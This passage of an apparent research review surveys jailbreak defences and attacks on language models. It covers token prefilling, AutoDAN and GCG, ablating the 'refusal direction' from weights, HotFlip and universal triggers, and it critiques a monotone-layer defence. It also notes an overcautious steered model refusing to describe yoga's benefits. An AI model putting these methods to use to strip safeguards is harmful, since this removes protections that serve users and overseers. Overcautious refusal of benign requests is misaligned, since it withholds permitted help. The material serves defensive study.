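Several open models that refused nearly every plain request refused fewer than 10% once their response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with the recovery method of Qi and colleagues still refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original refused at most 1.3%. The retraining didn't help against AutoDAN, which searches for persuasive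 prompts in ordinary language. That attack worked 94% of the time on the retrained Gemma and 92% of the time on the original.

Zhang and colleagues then found a way to restore refusals without retraining. Chat software marks the start of each model turn with a few special tokens. In safety training, refusals come straight after these tokens, so the researchers inserted the tokens again partway through a harmful answer and let the model write up to 20 more. If the new text contained a refusal, the software stopped the answer. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 now refused between 79% and 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 95%.

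A second version applies a linear probe to the hidden states at the inserted tokens, without waiting for the model to write a refusal. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. It stopped nearly all the harmful answers at every length, including those from models that seldom refused in words. It also reduced the average success rate of GCG, AutoDAN and two similar attacks to below 3%.

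These experiments suggest that the models' hidden states already carry a usable signal of harm, and that training has tied refusal too closely to one place in the conversation. The remedy, however, is a classifier that cuts off an answer, much like the safeguards that companies place around a model. It only works while the operator controls the software, since anyone running an open model can switch it off. The four attacks tested were also standard ones, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to keep the hidden states on the harmless side of the probe's threshold.

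### Continuation against refusal

If safety training leaves the habits of pretraining in place, conflict between the two should be detectable inside the network. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this conflict in attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. They studied two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, under an attack that moves a short agreeable phrase from inside the user's message to just after it. The words are the same, but the model treats the phrase there as something to continue.

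They ran both versions of a prompt, copied the output of one head at a time from the jailbroken run into the run that ended in a refusal, and measured how much the predictions changed. Most heads made little difference. The researchers then switched off the heads that mattered most. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made a jailbreak more likely, and a continuation head if it made a jailbreak less likely.

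Amplifying the heads also changed how often the attack worked. On one set of 100 requests to Llama 2, the attack normally worked on 58%. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

Deng and colleagues also steered each model by favouring the predictions that its safety heads made more likely over those that its continuation heads made more likely, then trained a copy to imitate the steered model. For the copy of Llama 2, the attack's success rate fell from 58% to 12% on this set and from 26% to 9% on another. For the copy of Qwen, it fell from 68% to 5% and from 36% to 8%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked about as well on Llama 2 but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 2.9 points, whereas the copy's score did not fall. Both methods improved safety by changing the model's weights, without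 changing its architecture.

The experiment limited each answer to 32 tokens, so the judge evaluated only the opening, where shallow training works best. A model that refuses for 32 tokens may still comply later. The study also covers only one type of attack. Still, it locates much of the conflict in attention, which the monotone proposal leaves unconstrained.

The safety heads did different jobs in the two models. The researchers told each model to accept harmful requests and reject harmless ones, so a correct reply showed that the model had recognised the harm. Switching off Llama 2's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. Switching off Qwen's had no effect, which suggests that they carry out the refusal rather than detect the harm.

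### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have studied refusal in the hidden state as a whole. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

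$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, which gave a set of candidate directions. From these they chose the one that worked best on separate test instructions. To remove it, they subtracted from every hidden state $h$ the part that lay along it:

$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. After the removal, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. When the researchers instead added $r$ to the hidden states, the models refused harmless requests too. One of them declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

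Editing a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction, and this requires no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues also found that optimised suffixes stop the refusal direction from spreading to later tokens. An attacker who can only change the text may therefore be able to weaken the same signal.

This result was striking evidence for the view that training is at fault. Refusal seemed to depend on a single removable component in models from five families, even though their developers had trained them in different ways. Later work has complicated this picture.

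In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech, declining a task the model can't do, and asking for missing information. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were clearly different. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

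Removing the direction for safety refusals had a different result. It largely ended those refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction built from all 11 kinds suppressed refusal more broadly. So one direction can control refusal without being the only place where the network represents it.

Even refusals on safety grounds may involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites two earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. They found that some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal direction, so a model can apparently represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

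The features that make a jailbreak work are even more varied. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's last hidden state whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods included in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models tested, and more than 80% for three. On methods left out of training, average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than chance.

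Changes to the hidden states based on non-linear probes also altered the models' behaviour more, and more reliably, than changes based on linear probes. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features, some of them non-linear. If so, training against one family of attacks may do little against another. Any architectural constraint that measures harm along a single fixed direction faces the same difficulty.

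### What attack practice, size and reasoning buy

The most direct way to train against jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the successful prompts to the training data with the right responses, and repeat. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studies how the results change with model size and the computing power used by attacker and defender. Its experiments mainly use classification tasks such as spotting spam, where a successful attack is easy to score but only loosely resembles a jailbreak.

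Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. With it, they learned more from each example, although each example took more computing power to train on. Attacks became steadily more successful as attackers used more computing power, even against the adversarially trained models, and in every model tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. The trends suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage by applying adversarial training to ever larger models, but this is an extrapolation from models far smaller than current commercial ones.

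Davies's results suggest that size alone is also a weak defence in commercial models. Extra reasoning before an answer seems to help more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let two early reasoning models reason for longer without training them against the attacks in the tests. Many attacks became less successful as reasoning increased, and some almost stopped working. The main exceptions were harmful requests whose wording exploited an ambiguity in the rules. More reasoning doesn't settle whether a request is allowed if the rules are unclear. FAR.AI's 2026 tests support the same conclusion.

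Reasoning fits the training view well because it lets the model work out what a disguised request means before it writes the first token of its answer, and it needs no new kind of layer. But a developer must still train the model to check requests as it reasons, and an attacker can try to make it reason less.

### Attacks that nobody thought of

Critics of safety training, including Cooper and colleagues, object that it covers only the attacks someone anticipated. Results from Claude v1.3 support this objection. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. It even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests they tested, some other attack worked.

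Defenders of training reply that it can target the weakness many attacks share. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples contained no optimised strings or unusual sampling settings, but the model retrained on them was better at resisting attacks that used either.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to spread safety more widely through the network. Earlier studies had found that refusal depends heavily on a few thousand neurons, mostly units in the feed-forward sublayers, and that anyone with the weights can delete them without much harm to the model's other abilities. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko located these neurons by comparing the model's activity on pairs of closely matched prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They then switched the neurons off in stages during preference training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without them.

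Afterwards, an attacker could delete three times as many neurons as in the original model with little effect on safety, and removing the refusal direction was also less effective. The four retrained models also resisted a broad range of black-box jailbreaks better, even though the training data contained no examples of those attacks. The success rate fell by as much as 90% for some attacks, but that is the best case and doesn't show how the method performs in general. Still, the improvement on unseen attacks directly answers the objection.

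It is only a partial answer. Gemma still failed against AutoDAN after recovery training, which shows that fixing one shared weakness can leave another in place, and the probes of Kirch and colleagues suggest that there are several. Ciphers are a particular problem for methods that rely on the model detecting harm partway through an answer. GPT-4 complied far more often when both the request and the answer were in Base64 than when only the request was, and Wei and colleagues took this to mean that readable text at the start of an answer helps trigger a refusal. If the whole answer is encoded, a model trained to stop partway through a harmful answer may never encounter the kind of text it learned to stop at.

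Even very good training can't guarantee that a model will resist every jailbreak. Developers can show that the attacks they tried failed, but they have to test each new one. A constraint built into the layers could in principle rule out some failures for every possible input, including those in which one feed-forward sublayer cancels a warning signal that an earlier one added.

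## The view that layers should be monotone

A feed-forward sublayer can cancel a warning signal even when nothing in the user's wording justifies it. Cooper and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder consider this a key cause of brittle behaviour and propose feed-forward sublayers that can't cancel warning signals.

Proponents of monotone layers observe that many additions to a text should move its meaning in only one direction. More evidence for a conclusion should not weaken it, and a more serious risk should not lead to a more permissive answer. If a user asks a model to explain a process and adds "leave out any actionable steps," the model should represent the longer request as at least as restrictive as the shorter one. Language models often don't behave this way, and an added restriction or clarification can change the answer unpredictably.

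Cooper and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward sublayers, but they don't measure how often those sublayers cancel anything. Instead, they cite three earlier works on monotone networks. One of these, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025), covers how to build and train such networks, not where transformers lose information. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's work gives some indirect support, since many of the neurons that refusal depends on are in feed-forward sublayers, but it doesn't show that other neurons there cancel their signal. The cancellation hypothesis is plausible but still needs a direct test.

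### What monotone means

A function is monotone if its outputs never fall when any of its inputs rises. For two vectors, write $x \le x'$ if no entry of $x$ is larger than the matching entry of $x'$. A function $f$ is then monotone if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

This ordering doesn't rank every pair of vectors. It puts $(1,1)$ above $(1,0)$, because the first entries are equal and the second entry is larger, but it doesn't rank $(1,0)$ against $(0,1)$. For such a pair, monotonicity doesn't guarantee any order between the outputs.

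Developers can aim for monotonicity through training or through design. In the training approach, which Sartor and colleagues call soft monotonicity, the developer adds a penalty whenever the network responds in the wrong direction to a training example. The network stays fully flexible, but it may still respond in the wrong direction to inputs unlike those in training. Hard monotonicity restricts the network's design so that it can only represent monotone functions. Cooper and colleagues chose hard monotonicity because jailbreaks usually work by giving a model inputs unlike its training examples.

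Supporters of monotone layers also borrow from control theory, where engineers use monotonicity to analyse systems too large to check state by state, such as power grids. If the input to a monotone system lies between a low value and a high one, the output must lie between the outputs for those two values, so engineers can bound the output for every input in that range with two calculations.

### Circuits without negation

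Cooper and colleagues draw their closest parallel with monotone Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit combines values of 0 (false) and 1 (true) using AND, OR and NOT gates. A monotone circuit has no NOT gates. *The Story of Sunflowers* (2025), a combinatorics survey, notes that changing an input of such a circuit from 0 to 1 can therefore never change the output from 1 to 0.

A fire alarm, for example, should ring when there is smoke unless someone has switched on maintenance mode. An ordinary circuit can compute this as "smoke AND NOT maintenance", but a monotone circuit with the same two inputs can't, because switching an input on can never turn its output off. An engineer can build the alarm from monotone gates by adding an input that is 1 when maintenance mode is off and combining it with the smoke input through an AND gate. An inspector can then see the exception as a labelled input, and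 no gate inside the circuit can introduce another.

Cooper and colleagues want the same restriction in a language model. Only something outside the constrained layers may introduce a reversal of meaning, and the layers may only build on it. Under the rule for circuits, changing an input from false to true can never change an output from true to false. They summarize this as "truth cannot be undone by downstream computation", which is slightly too strong, because an AND gate that receives a 1 and a 0 outputs 0 even though one input is true.

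They add that the restriction doesn't reduce what a circuit can express, which is true if the circuit also receives the opposite of every input. *Attribute-Based Encryption for Circuits from Multilinear Maps* (Sahai and Waters, 2012) describes the standard conversion. It makes a copy of the circuit in which every wire carries the opposite value, using De Morgan's rules to exchange AND and OR gates. It then replaces each NOT gate in either circuit with the matching wire from the other. NOT gates remain only at the inputs, the circuit is at most twice as large, and the longest path through it is no longer than before.

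Without those opposite inputs, a monotone circuit can compute only monotone functions, and even some of those require impractically many gates. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) studies circuits that add and multiply numbers, which are somewhat closer to a neural network than circuits of AND and OR gates. It constructs a polynomial in $n$ variables, with no negative coefficients, for which the number of gates an ordinary circuit needs grows roughly as $n^3$. For any circuit that never subtracts, the number grows exponentially with $n$. These results concern exact computation as circuits grow, so they don't predict how well a small monotone network will summarise news. But they do mean that the analogy supports the claim of undiminished expressive power only if the rest of the transformer supplies the missing negations.

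### Why attention stays free

Cooper and colleagues assign the job of handling negation to attention. In ordinary language, negation is a relation between words. A model processing "how to avoid making a toxic gas while cleaning" has to connect "avoid" with "making a toxic gas" to identify the request as being about safety. Only attention can do this, because feed-forward sublayers process each token separately.

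Attention must be able to lower a signal as well as raise it. The weights it places on tokens are always positive, but it also multiplies the tokens' representations by learned matrices, which can contain negative numbers. Attention can therefore use "avoid" to reduce a measure of harm at "gas". Monotone attention couldn't do this, and a model built from it would have trouble with any sentence in which one word reverses the meaning of another.

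In this design, attention determines how the parts of a text relate to one another, including any negation, contrast or exception, and the feed-forward sublayers refine the result without reversing it. A researcher who wanted to know why a warning had disappeared would have fewer places to look, which is what Cooper and colleagues mean when they call such representations "auditable". The researcher would still have to check normalisation as well as attention, because normalisation is also unconstrained and can lower one entry of a hidden state when another rises. Cooper and colleagues claim monotonicity only for each feed-forward sublayer, not for the model as a whole.

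### Semantic axes

The entries of a hidden state have no agreed meaning, so requiring that no entry decrease would not protect anything in particular. Cooper and colleagues therefore measure the hidden state along chosen directions, which they call semantic axes. One axis might measure how harmful a request is, and another how strictly the request limits the answer.

Suppose a hidden state $h$ has $d$ entries and there are $p$ axes. Each axis is a list of $d$ numbers, and the $p$ lists form the rows of a matrix $A$. Multiplying the matrix by the hidden state gives one reading per axis:

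$$s = Ah$$

Cooper and colleagues call these readings semantic coordinates. One hidden state counts as stronger than another if none of its readings is lower. To find the axes, they suggest collecting pairs of prompts in which one is clearly stronger, training a linear probe to identify the stronger one, and using the probe's weights as a row of $A$. Alternatively, a researcher can take directions from existing classifiers. In both cases $A$ must stay fixed while the model trains, since otherwise training could satisfy the constraint by changing what the axes measure.

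A layer also has to turn a change in the readings back into a change in the hidden state. For this it uses a second fixed matrix, $A^{\dagger}$, with the property

$$AA^{\dagger} = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. If a layer wants to raise the harm reading by 0.5 and leave the others alone, $A^{\dagger}$ gives a change to the hidden state that does exactly that. Such a matrix exists only if no axis is a weighted sum of the others.

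This condition is a problem for the circuit analogy. The conversion that Sahai and Waters describe requires every input together with its negation. Here, that would mean an axis for harm and another for its exact negation, but the condition excludes the second axis because it is the harm axis multiplied by $-1$. A developer could add a separately trained axis for harmlessness that isn't the exact negation of the harm axis, but the layer would then receive only an approximate negation, and the proof that circuits lose no expressive power wouldn't apply.

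If $A$ is the identity matrix, each entry of the hidden state is its own axis. The constraint then covers the whole hidden state, but a higher reading no longer means more harm or more caution. Cooper and colleagues don't report which axes their experiment used, or how many, so readers can't tell whether the trained model protected any reading related to safety.

### The update and its proof

In place of each ordinary feed-forward sublayer, Cooper and colleagues use the update

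$$F(h) = h + A^{\dagger}g(Ah)$$

The layer takes the readings $Ah$, passes them through a small network $g$, converts the result back into a change to the hidden state, and adds that change to $h$. With two layers of weights, the small network is

$$g(s) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants called biases, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that the network applies to each number separately. The constraint is that no entry of $W_1$ or $W_2$ may be negative and that $\sigma$ must never decrease. The biases can have either sign.

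The proof that this update preserves order is short. Take two hidden states whose readings satisfy $s \le s'$. Multiplying by $W_1$ keeps the order, because each entry of $W_1(s'-s)$ is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. Adding the same bias to both sides changes nothing, and neither does applying a function that never decreases. The same reasoning covers $W_2$ and $b_2$, so $g(s) \le g(s')$. The readings after the whole update are

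$$AF(h) = Ah + AA^{\dagger}g(Ah) = s + g(s)$$

Both terms preserve the order, so their sum does too. This holds for every pair of hidden states that the axes can rank, including those produced by prompts no developer anticipated.

Ordinary training would soon break the constraint, because gradient updates push some weights below zero. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by training a different set of numbers $V$, which can take any value, and calculating each weight from them with the softplus function:

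$$W = \log(1+e^{V})$$

A trained value of $-3$ gives a weight of about 0.05, a value of 0 gives about 0.69, and a value of 3 gives about 3.05. The weight can get arbitrarily close to zero but always stays positive. Sartor and colleagues mention squaring and taking absolute values as more common ways to get the same effect.

### A layer with two axes

A very small layer shows what the constraint prevents. Let the first reading measure how strongly the model recognises harm, and the second how strongly it registers a benign framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel. Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Set both biases to zero and use the weights

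$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Softplus can't produce an exact zero, so the zeros here stand for very small weights. Write $T(s)=s+g(s)$ for the readings after the layer.

A plainly harmful request has readings $(1,0)$. Multiplying by $W_1$ gives $(1,1)$, ReLU changes nothing, and multiplying by $W_2$ gives $(0.5,0.5)$. Adding the original readings gives

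$$T(1,0)=(1.5,\;0.5)$$

Now the user adds the story about a novel, and suppose that this raises the framing reading to 1 without changing the harm reading. $W_1$ turns $(1,1)$ into $(1,2)$, $W_2$ turns that into $(0.5,1)$, and the result is

$$T(1,1)=(1.5,\;2)$$

The layer has registered the framing, and the harm reading is the same as before.

An ordinary layer could have a negative weight in $W_2$:

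$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain request now comes out with a harm reading of 0.5 and the framed request with $-0.5$, although both went in with the same reading. If later layers refuse only when the reading is positive, the framed request gets past them and the user has found a jailbreak. This happens because the negative weight lets a unit that responds to framing subtract from the harm reading. Softplus prevents this by keeping the weight positive.

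Under the constraint, harm readings can still fall as they pass through the network. If the monotone layer has a bias of $-1$ on its harm output, both requests come out with a harm reading of 0.5, down from 1. Because the reading falls equally for both, the framing gives the user no advantage.

The example also shows that, with a monotone layer, two calculations can cover a whole range of inputs. The original layer gives a harm reading of 1.5 at framing strengths 0 and 1, so it must give 1.5 at every strength between them. If a layer has negative weights, the readings at the two ends don't determine the readings between them.

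A monotone layer treats honest and dishonest framing the same way. Sometimes the context makes a request harmless, and the harm reading should fall. The layer can't lower that reading in response to a higher framing reading, so attention has to make the correction before the layer receives the hidden state.

### The test on a summarising model

Cooper and colleagues tried the design on T5-small, a transformer with about 60 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the 7-billion-parameter chat models in most jailbreak studies. T5-small has six layers that read the input and six that write the output, and its hidden states have 512 entries. The researchers replaced all of its feed-forward sublayers, which contain about 24 million of its parameters, with monotone ones.

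The task was summarisation. They fine-tuned the monotone model and a baseline, an ordinary T5-small, on the same set of about 150,000 dialogues, articles and scientific abstracts with their summaries. They also kept a pretrained T5-small without this fine-tuning for comparison. They trained the two fine-tuned models almost identically, but gave the monotone one a longer warm-up, the early phase in which the size of the updates gradually increases. The paper's table of training results lists six passes through the data for the baseline and seven for the monotone model, while its appendix lists seven for both.

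The monotone model's new networks $g$ began close to zero, so its feed-forward sublayers did almost nothing at first, and the model lost whatever the pretrained sublayers had contributed. Its loss, which measures how improbable the correct summary is under the model, therefore started higher than the baseline's, at 4.97 compared with 2.94. By the end of training, it had fallen to 2.54, compared with 2.21 for the baseline.

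Cooper and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of a human-written summary's wording reappears in the same order. The table shows the scores on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and the results of the two attacks they tried. The summary scores come from 200 articles, the HotFlip figures from 100 and the trigger figures from 120.

| Model | ROUGE-L | HotFlip success rate | Average rise in loss under HotFlip | Rise in loss with a universal trigger |
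|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% | 0.97% |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% | 0.89% |
| Monotone | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% | 0.73% |

The monotone model scored 0.8 ROUGE-L points below the baseline, and 0.4 points below it on a second set of news articles. With 200 articles per test, the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the true drop could be close to zero or somewhat larger than measured. The researchers overstate this result by calling the conversion of a pretrained model "lossless", since the monotone model had the lowest average on every summary score they report for CNN/DailyMail.

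In a like-for-like comparison, HotFlip succeeded 63% of the time against the fine-tuned baseline and 19% of the time against the monotone model. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 69% to 19%, which compares the monotone model with one that never had the fine-tuning. The abstract also describes the loss of summary quality as marginal, which is true only relative to the fine-tuned baseline. The monotone model scored 0.8 ROUGE-L points below that baseline, but 2.4 points, or about 9%, below the pretrained model. Compared with the baseline, the monotone model still greatly reduces the attack's success rate with a small loss of quality.

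### Swapping words with HotFlip

HotFlip is a white-box attack that replaces a few characters or words in a text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed it to avoid testing every possible replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 500-token article allows about 15 million single swaps, and an attacker testing them all would have to run the model once for each.

Gradients give a quick estimate instead. Suppose the token at some position has the vector $e_a$ and a possible replacement has the vector $e_b$. If $L$ is the model's loss and $\nabla L$ its gradient with respect to the vector at that position, the swap changes the loss by approximately

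$$\Delta L \approx (e_b-e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla L$$

A single gradient calculation gives $\nabla L$ for every position, and the attacker can then use simple multiplication to estimate the effect of every swap and rank them. The estimate is exact only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so some promising swaps don't work. GCG reduces this problem by testing its candidate swaps on the model before choosing one.

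In the original work, Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that sorted news stories by topic and read them one character at a time. On average, changing about 4% of the characters made it choose the wrong topic. Human readers classified the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals, so the errors came from a weakness in the model rather than a real change in the text.

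Ebrahimi and colleagues warned that swapping whole words is different because it can change a text's meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a model ought to respond to the change. When they allowed only swaps between similar words of the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a word-level classifier on just 41 reviews, about 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token swaps per article. Their attack finds the five positions with the largest gradients and replaces the tokens there with the ones estimated to do the most damage. They don't describe checking that the article keeps its meaning. If a swap changes a name or a number, the original summary no longer fits the article, and a higher loss on that summary is partly the right response. This problem affects all three models, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but the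 baseline's 63% probably includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong.

### What counted as a success

The paper's description of its method counts an attack as successful if it lowers the ROUGE-L score by more than 10%, but its results section counts an attack as successful if it raises the loss by more than 10%. The results appear to use the loss. For the baseline, an average loss increase of 0.35 corresponds to an average degradation of 16.2%. This implies a loss of about 2.2 before the attack, which is close to the baseline's loss of 2.21 at the end of training.

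Under the loss-based definition, an attack can succeed without changing the model's summary. The loss measures how improbable the human-written summary is under the model, and it can rise by 10% while the model's most likely summary stays the same. The definition also slightly favours the monotone model, because its loss starts higher and a 10% rise therefore requires a larger absolute increase. But the attack raised its loss by only 0.14 on average, compared with 0.35 for the baseline, so this advantage explains only a small part of the difference.

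With 100 articles, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for the baseline's 63% and about eight for the monotone model's 19%, so the choice of articles is very unlikely to explain the gap. It is unknown how much the gap would vary between training runs. According to the paper's appendix, results are averaged over five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, but its tables report a single seed. Cooper and colleagues repeated the HotFlip test with two more seeds on the same trained models and got identical results. This is expected, because the attack as they describe it makes no random choices, and it provides no evidence about a second pair of trained models.

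### Universal triggers

The other attack used universal triggers, which are short strings that an attacker can add to any input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced them with a search based on HotFlip. The attacker starts with a string of repeated filler words, uses the average gradient over a batch of inputs to replace tokens in the string to make the desired output more likely, and repeats this with new batches. After the search, anyone can use the string without access to the model.

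Triggers were effective against the models of the time. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and adding a single word cut accuracy on pairs where it did from 89.94% to 0.55%. Adding three words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues also found triggers that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text, and a trigger found using a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

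In the monotone experiment, triggers raised the loss by less than 1% for all three models. The monotone model had the smallest increase, but Cooper and colleagues accept that the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. They suggest that strings that aren't tailored to a particular input have limited effect on models like T5.

A weak search could also explain the result. Cooper and colleagues built their triggers from 80 articles, with three starts of 50 steps each, and drew candidate tokens from a list that favoured punctuation, special characters and common words. Wallace and colleagues used gradients to rank the entire vocabulary. It is also easier to find a string that makes one chosen output more likely than one that makes hundreds of different summaries less likely. Zou and colleagues pursued the first, narrower kind of goal, and their universal suffixes worked on text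 generators far larger than T5-small. An attack that barely affects the unprotected models can't show whether a defence helps.

### Why the constraint might weaken an attack

Cooper and colleagues offer an explanation for the HotFlip result that starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input rises slightly. For the monotone layer in the worked example and the version with a negative weight, the Jacobians are

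$$J_{\text{monotone}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{ordinary}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry, the effect of framing on harm, is $-1$ in the ordinary layer and zero in the monotone one. The monotone layer's non-negative weights guarantee that none of its entries are negative. An attacker's gradient passes backwards through these tables from the loss to the tokens.

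However, having no negative entries doesn't make gradients small, and in this example it makes them larger. If the later layers pass back a gradient of $(1,1)$, the monotone layer turns it into $(2,1.5)$. The ordinary layer turns it into $(1,0.5)$ because the negative entry cancels part of the signal.

The explanation therefore also assumes that $\sigma$ flattens out for large inputs, as an S-shaped function does. A unit on the flat part hardly responds to small changes, so it passes back almost no gradient. In a monotone layer, raising any reading can only push such a unit further along the flat part, so it stays unresponsive. An attacker whose changes raise the readings would have fewer and fewer responsive units to work with. But lowering a reading could make a unit responsive again, and the part of the gradient that bypasses $g$ never disappears. Cooper and colleagues present this as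 a plausible mechanism and do not claim a general guarantee.

They don't say which function they used for $\sigma$, and they don't report measuring gradients or counting flat units in the trained model. Their argument wouldn't apply to ReLU, the function in the worked example, because ReLU never flattens for large inputs. Sartor and colleagues also point out that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, roughly those that never curve downwards. If flat units do explain the result, HotFlip may have failed because its gradients had become uninformative while damaging swaps still existed, a problem known as gradient masking.

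### No refusals to break

Cooper and colleagues write that monotone transformers resist "adversarial and jailbreak attacks" better than ordinary ones. Their experiments included no jailbreak prompts, and none of the three models had safety training. T5-small summarises whatever text it receives, so it has no refusals for an attacker to get past. The HotFlip attack tests the first kind of brittleness, in which replacing a few tokens changes a model's output. The experiments didn't test role-play, ciphers or any other change in the form of a request.

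The paper's theory and its experiment support different claims. The proof shows that added framing can't lower a harm reading inside a monotone feed-forward sublayer, provided the axis measures harm. In the experiment, one small summarising model became less sensitive to word swaps after its feed-forward sublayers were replaced, but nobody has checked whether this happened because its readings kept their order. Cooper and colleagues posted the preprint in February 2026, and no other group appears to have published a replication or a test on a model that refuses requests.

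## The view that layers should limit amplification or keep instructions apart from data

A monotone layer limits the direction in which a reading can move, but not how far. The small layer in the worked example turned a rise of 1 in the harm reading into a rise of 1.5, and twelve such layers in a row would turn it into about 130. Ordinary layers can also enlarge differences, so an attacker who changes a few tokens may cause a large change in the output. Some researchers therefore want to limit how much each layer can enlarge a difference. Others would change the vectors that enter the first layer, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction than in a document.

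### How differences grow from layer to layer

Mathematicians measure amplification with the Lipschitz constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard definition. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$ satisfies

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\,\|u-v\|$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $K$ for which this holds. If it is 3, inputs that are 0.1 apart can't produce outputs more than 0.3 apart.

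When one function feeds into another, their bounds multiply, and when a network adds two outputs, their bounds add. A transformer does both, since each layer adds its result to the existing hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer. Passing the hidden state through unchanged has a constant of 1, so if the added part also has a constant of 1, the layer can double a difference. Twelve such layers can multiply it by $2^{12}$, or 4,096, in the worst case, where every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can.

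A limit on amplification gives a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no input change within a stated set can alter the output. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain the calculation in *LipNeXt*. Suppose a system refuses whenever a score $f(x)$ is positive. If the limit is $K$, moving the input changes the score by at most $K$ times the distance moved, so the system must refuse every input closer to $x$ than $f(x)/K$. For a score of 8, the certificate covers a radius of 4 when $K$ is 2, but only about 0.002 when $K$ is 4,096. The proof holds for every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

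### Enforcing a limit in a transformer

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept transformers within a chosen Lipschitz bound throughout training. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its Lipschitz constant is its largest stretching factor. After each training step, the researchers reduced any factor that exceeded a cap. One method scales down the whole matrix, while another shrinks the largest factors and leaves the small ones almost unchanged. They mostly used an optimiser called Muon, whose updates have a known maximum size, so they could calculate how much to shrink the matrices at each step.

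They also changed the way a layer adds its result to the hidden state. In a network with $N$ layers, the new hidden state is a weighted average:

$$h' = \frac{N-1}{N}\,h+\frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(h)$$

If the block has a constant of 1, the average does too, and twelve layers can no longer enlarge a difference at all.

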